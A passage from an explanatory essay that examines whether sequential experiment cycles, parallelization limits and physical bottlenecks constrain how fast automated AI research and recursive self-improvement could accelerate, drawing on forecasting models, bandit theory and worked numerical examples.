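| Protein synthesis, Smith and colleagues | 6 | 1,656 to 7,809 | 6 months | Preparation between rounds |
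| Antibodies, Twist Bioscience | 4 | Hundreds | About 4 to 6 months | Probably laboratory latency |
| Overnight chemistry plan, *La Agente Óptima* | 8 | 1 | One night | Capacity |
| Model training with ten agents, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* | About 20 per agent | 10 at a time | 11 hours for 200 trials | Capacity |

The three biological campaigns used four to six rounds, close to the number that follows from the worst-case theorems. This is probably a coincidence, because the researchers were searching for good designs rather than minimizing regret, and their results were still improving when they stopped. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that ran three rounds on an enzyme that copies DNA. The share of successful variants rose from about 60% to 65% and then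 70%, so a fourth round might also have helped.

A quicker test shortens every cycle, but it may favour the wrong design. Singh and colleagues screened their enzymes in a crude mixture that contained a chemical to stop the enzymes from breaking down. They later found that some of their best variants were highly active only with one component of that chemical. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem with container size. The mixture that made protein most cheaply in test tubes produced only 0.29 grams per litre in the small wells they used for screening. Another produced 0.78 grams per litre in the wells but cost about 10% more per gram in tubes. They therefore retested the leading mixtures in larger containers, which added a slower step to the loop.

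Verification can also take longer than the experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, runs cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A jammed rack or an empty container can stop the lab until a student logs in to fix it. In 2023, its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but they later had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. If the next batch depends on whether a result is right, the cycle includes the time it takes to check that result.

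## Does this limit how fast automated research can go?

If AI systems can do research, a company with enough computers can have as many researchers as it likes. Some forecasters expect these researchers to improve AI, which would supply still more researchers, so that progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. Others expect experiments to limit progress, because they take time and often have to happen in a certain order. Knowing the minimum number of cycles in a batched experiment settles only a small part of this dispute.

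### Progress that speeds itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the usual model with a toy example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two AI systems. The next doubling is harder and takes three papers, but two systems write them in a month and a half. The one after that takes 4.5 papers, which four systems write in just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take eight months in total.

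If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. Progress slows because research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. Forethought measures this balance with r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

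Forethought estimates that r is roughly 0.5 to 2 after accounting for a fixed stock of computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held progress back.

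Forethought does not expect infinite progress, and the toy example becomes hard to believe long before that point. By the 31st doubling, about a billion AI systems would have to write 380,000 papers in 16 minutes. That is roughly 2,800 systems per paper, and hardly any paper could build on another written in the same 16 minutes.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues that the usual models assume researchers can divide their work without limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that a second research team doing identical work adds no new ideas, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of robots made. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine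 the results.

His main example is raising the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel, but somebody would have to develop the simulator first.

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They also include software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can put to use. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 50,000 of them productively, doubling the number of researchers achieves nothing, but better coordination tools help immediately.

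The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the standard model's conclusion survives.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort grows, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

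Trammell's accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, develops the model. He still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates alone are not enough to tell whether or when one will happen. This is compatible with the view in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that assuming hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make almost no difference is a strong assumption.

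Trammell identifies two obstacles to dividing AI research. One is coordination, because researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. In the model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers must catch up with existing knowledge before they can add to it, and the speed of progress grows only as the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. AI systems may do much better, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records. He expects this to give automated research a large one-time advantage.

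The other obstacle is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that this could become more of a problem as AI researchers multiply, because they might first divide up the tasks that are easiest to share, leaving each additional researcher with work that is increasingly hard to do in parallel.

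### From one question to a chain of questions

According to the batch theorems, a single question with a fixed list of options needs only a few sequential cycles. About three cycles before the final batch are enough to limit losses over a million trials. Most AI experiments are closer to pure exploration, because a failed training run usually wastes computer time without harming anyone. One cycle can therefore settle the question if a company has enough computers to test every option at once.

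Research usually involves many questions, and the answer to one often creates the options for the next. A team that finds a better way to train a model can then test changes that would have made no sense with the old method. If the longest chain of dependent questions has L links and each link takes c cycles, then

$$\text{total time}\;\ge\;L\times c\times(\text{latency}+\text{analysis time}).$$

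This formula is an inference from the two arguments combined, not a bandit theorem. Bandit theory gives a minimum for c under the conditions described in earlier sections, but it doesn't constrain L.

Suppose a project has 50 questions, each dependent on the answer to the one before, and each question takes four week-long cycles. The project then takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years, even with unlimited researchers. Four cycles per question is at the low end of what the biological campaigns in the previous section used. One cycle might be enough with unlimited capacity, while each question would take 19 if low regret were needed whatever the gap. The table shows the total for 50 questions.

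| Cycles per question | One hour per cycle | One day per cycle | One week per cycle | Three months per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 50 days | 1 year | 12.5 years |
| 4 | 8 days | 200 days | 3.8 years | 50 years |
| 19 | 40 days | 2.6 years | 18 years | 240 years |

The speed of automated research depends far more on how long each cycle takes than on whether a question needs one cycle or four. Adding researchers does not change the log log T in the theorems much, so the theorems alone are weak evidence that automated research must be slow.

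L counts only questions that depend on one another, so the total number of questions can also be misleading. If the 50 questions form five separate chains of ten, five teams can work in parallel and finish in 40 weeks. Once every chain has a team, more teams can only help with the work within individual questions, which is one way to picture Trammell's limit on how many researchers a project can use.

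### If cycles keep getting shorter

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that every cycle takes a week. With better AI software, the next AI experiment needs less computing power and potentially less time. Forethought imagines algorithms that make training 30 times as efficient. A company could then cut a two-month training run to about 20 days while training a system ten times as large. It could also replace large experiments with small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

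Suppose each question in the chain takes 10% less time than the one before. The 50 questions then take about 40 weeks instead of 200. A chain of 500 questions, or any longer chain, would also take about 40 weeks, because the times shrink so fast that they never add up to more than that.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that runaway growth depends crucially on the generation time, which is how long an improvement in AI takes to produce the next one. Infinite progress in a finite time requires infinitely many generations, so their lengths must add up to a finite total. This is impossible if no generation can be shorter than some minimum, however much each generation achieves.

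Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds to try, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Improving pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. If the shortest possible cycle in the 50-question example is one day, the project takes about a year, and each additional question adds four days.

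A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of the current capability to the total. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. At three months per generation, this takes 15 months. The minimum limits how often improvements can build on each other, but not how large each one is. Something else would have to keep them small, such as a long chain of questions within each generation.

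Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a model where each improvement raises research productivity after a delay. If the ratio of this feedback to the rate at which research gets harder is 1.5 and the delay is three months, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most about fivefold in a year, even if research within each cycle becomes extremely fast. Burtsev adds that limits on working in parallel could slow progress before the delay does.

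Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Improving a model after its main training takes less time, but they think it is unclear how far this can go. They are also unsure how far small experiments can go, since these may reveal little about what works in the largest systems. A small experiment in effect simulates a large one, so it has the limits of a simulator. The case for shorter cycles is therefore strong for changes whose effects are predictable across sizes, and weak for changes that matter only at the largest scale.

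### Guessing ahead and testing several branches

Better researchers may also need to wait for fewer experimental results. Forethought expects AI systems to choose more promising experiments, remove design flaws before starting, stop runs as soon as the important results are in, and combine each result with everything already known. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

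Predictions can save a lot of time even if they are often wrong. Suppose AI researchers can predict the answer to each of the 50 questions with 80% accuracy. They could begin testing all 50 at once, each on the assumption that their predictions for the earlier questions are right. The results would be valid up to and including the first question they predicted wrongly, and the researchers would restart from the next one. They can expect about ten mistakes that force a restart, so the project would take about 11 stages of four cycles, or 44 weeks instead of 200. With 50% accuracy, it would take about two years.

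This calculation is also only an illustration. It assumes that researchers can formulate question 30 before they know the answers to the first 29. They can do this if the possible answers are familiar and they only have to judge which is likely, but not if an experiment reveals something nobody had thought of. Greater skill therefore saves the most time in fields where researchers already know roughly what they might find.

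Researchers who cannot predict the answers can prepare a separate branch for each possible answer, as with the digit lock. If every question has ten possible answers, about a million branches reduce the chain to nine stages, or 36 weeks, and a trillion reduce it to five. Every branch needs enough trials to give a reliable answer, so a company with limited computing power might do better to follow its most likely predictions.

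Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, used a model of sequential decisions to work out how many competing projects the US Air Force should run at once. The model supported an earlier conclusion from RAND that parallel projects are most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted large technical advances. AI researchers could likewise test many branches with small models and save the largest training runs for the few that do best.

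### When experiments depend on the physical world

The case for slow progress is stronger when experiments are run outside a computer. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in fields such as biology may depend more on real-world feedback, which can be slower, noisier or more expensive. They also accept that even AI systems far more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval take time.

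A few slow questions can account for most of the time the whole chain takes. Suppose 45 of the 50 questions need only computer experiments that take a day per cycle, while the other five need trials that take six months per cycle. At four cycles per question, the 45 fast questions take about six months in total and the five slow ones take ten years. Making the computer experiments instant would shorten the project by less than 5%.

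Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* presents a more general economic model that covers fields from cancer treatments to software design. In this model, AI's effect on a field depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A bottleneck is strong if progress on other tasks cannot make up for slow progress on that one.

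Amdahl's law covers the case where nothing can replace the slow tasks. If AI takes over 80% of the work in a field and does it 100 times as fast, the field becomes 4.8 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times as fast raises this only to 5.0. The bottleneck is weaker if, for example, extra simulations can replace some of the slow experiments. Under a formula economists often use for tasks that can partly replace one another, the field would be about 40 times as fast with the first AI and 250 times as fast with the second. (These numbers are illustrations, not Jones's estimates.)

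Better AI can also weaken a bottleneck by learning to do the tasks that still need people. In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks that only people can do limit research capacity. More efficient AI brings research closer to that limit, and more capable AI raises it. If AI takes over the human tasks too slowly, progress stops accelerating. A six-month experiment is harder to remove than a human task, because an AI that takes it over, however capable, still has to wait for the result.

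AI companies show some evidence of this gap between faster work and faster progress. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The pace of the company's overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while its staff informally reported that internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive.

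If both figures are right and the slow tasks have no substitutes, the tools speed up about 55% of the work. But the public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, and staff may have overestimated their gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a general reason to expect a gap: labour accounts for only part of research. O'Shei argues that even very fast engineers need computers, power and clean data to test their ideas.

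### Waiting for a calculation

A long chain of experiments is different from a long calculation. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) is about calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. To simulate next week's weather, for example, a computer works forward from the present in small steps. Using more processors can make each step faster, up to a point, but they can't compute Thursday's weather until they have computed Wednesday's.

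A faster chip or a better algorithm can finish a computation sooner because all the information it needs is available at the start. An experimenter has to wait for information that only the experiment can provide, so a trial that measures three-year survival takes at least three years, however fast the chips are. The lower bounds in bandit theory count only these waits for new data.

In AI research, an experiment is often a long calculation. Training changes a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so a run of 100,000 one-second steps takes about 28 hours. A second data centre can test another method during that time, but it can speed up the first run only by making its steps shorter or fewer. Trammell similarly notes that more computing power allows more experiments at once, while only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one.

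The time limit on AI research is less rigid than the limit on medicine, because AI researchers can shorten later experiments by designing more efficient training methods and, eventually, faster chips. But finding each improvement may itself require several experiments in sequence, and new chips also depend on manufacturing that can take years.

### Measuring how long the chains are

The length of research chains has the least evidence of any part of the calculation. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs and other slow processes would hold back automated AI research. They also warn that growth models rely on historical growth of a few percent a year and may fail when research labour becomes enormous, partly because researchers must solve some problems in sequence.

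Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time and find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would have to separate this effect from the slowdown that occurs as easy improvements run out. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly parallelization technology can raise the limit on useful group size.

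His paper also suggests studying improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works about equally well without the others, researchers could have found them all at the same time, so the chain of dependent steps was short. If later improvements work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. Fifty improvements could therefore have required 50 sequential steps, five, or only one.

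The time per link would be easier to measure, since companies know how long their training runs take. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A steady fall in those times would matter more for the risk of runaway progress than a rise in the number of AI researchers.
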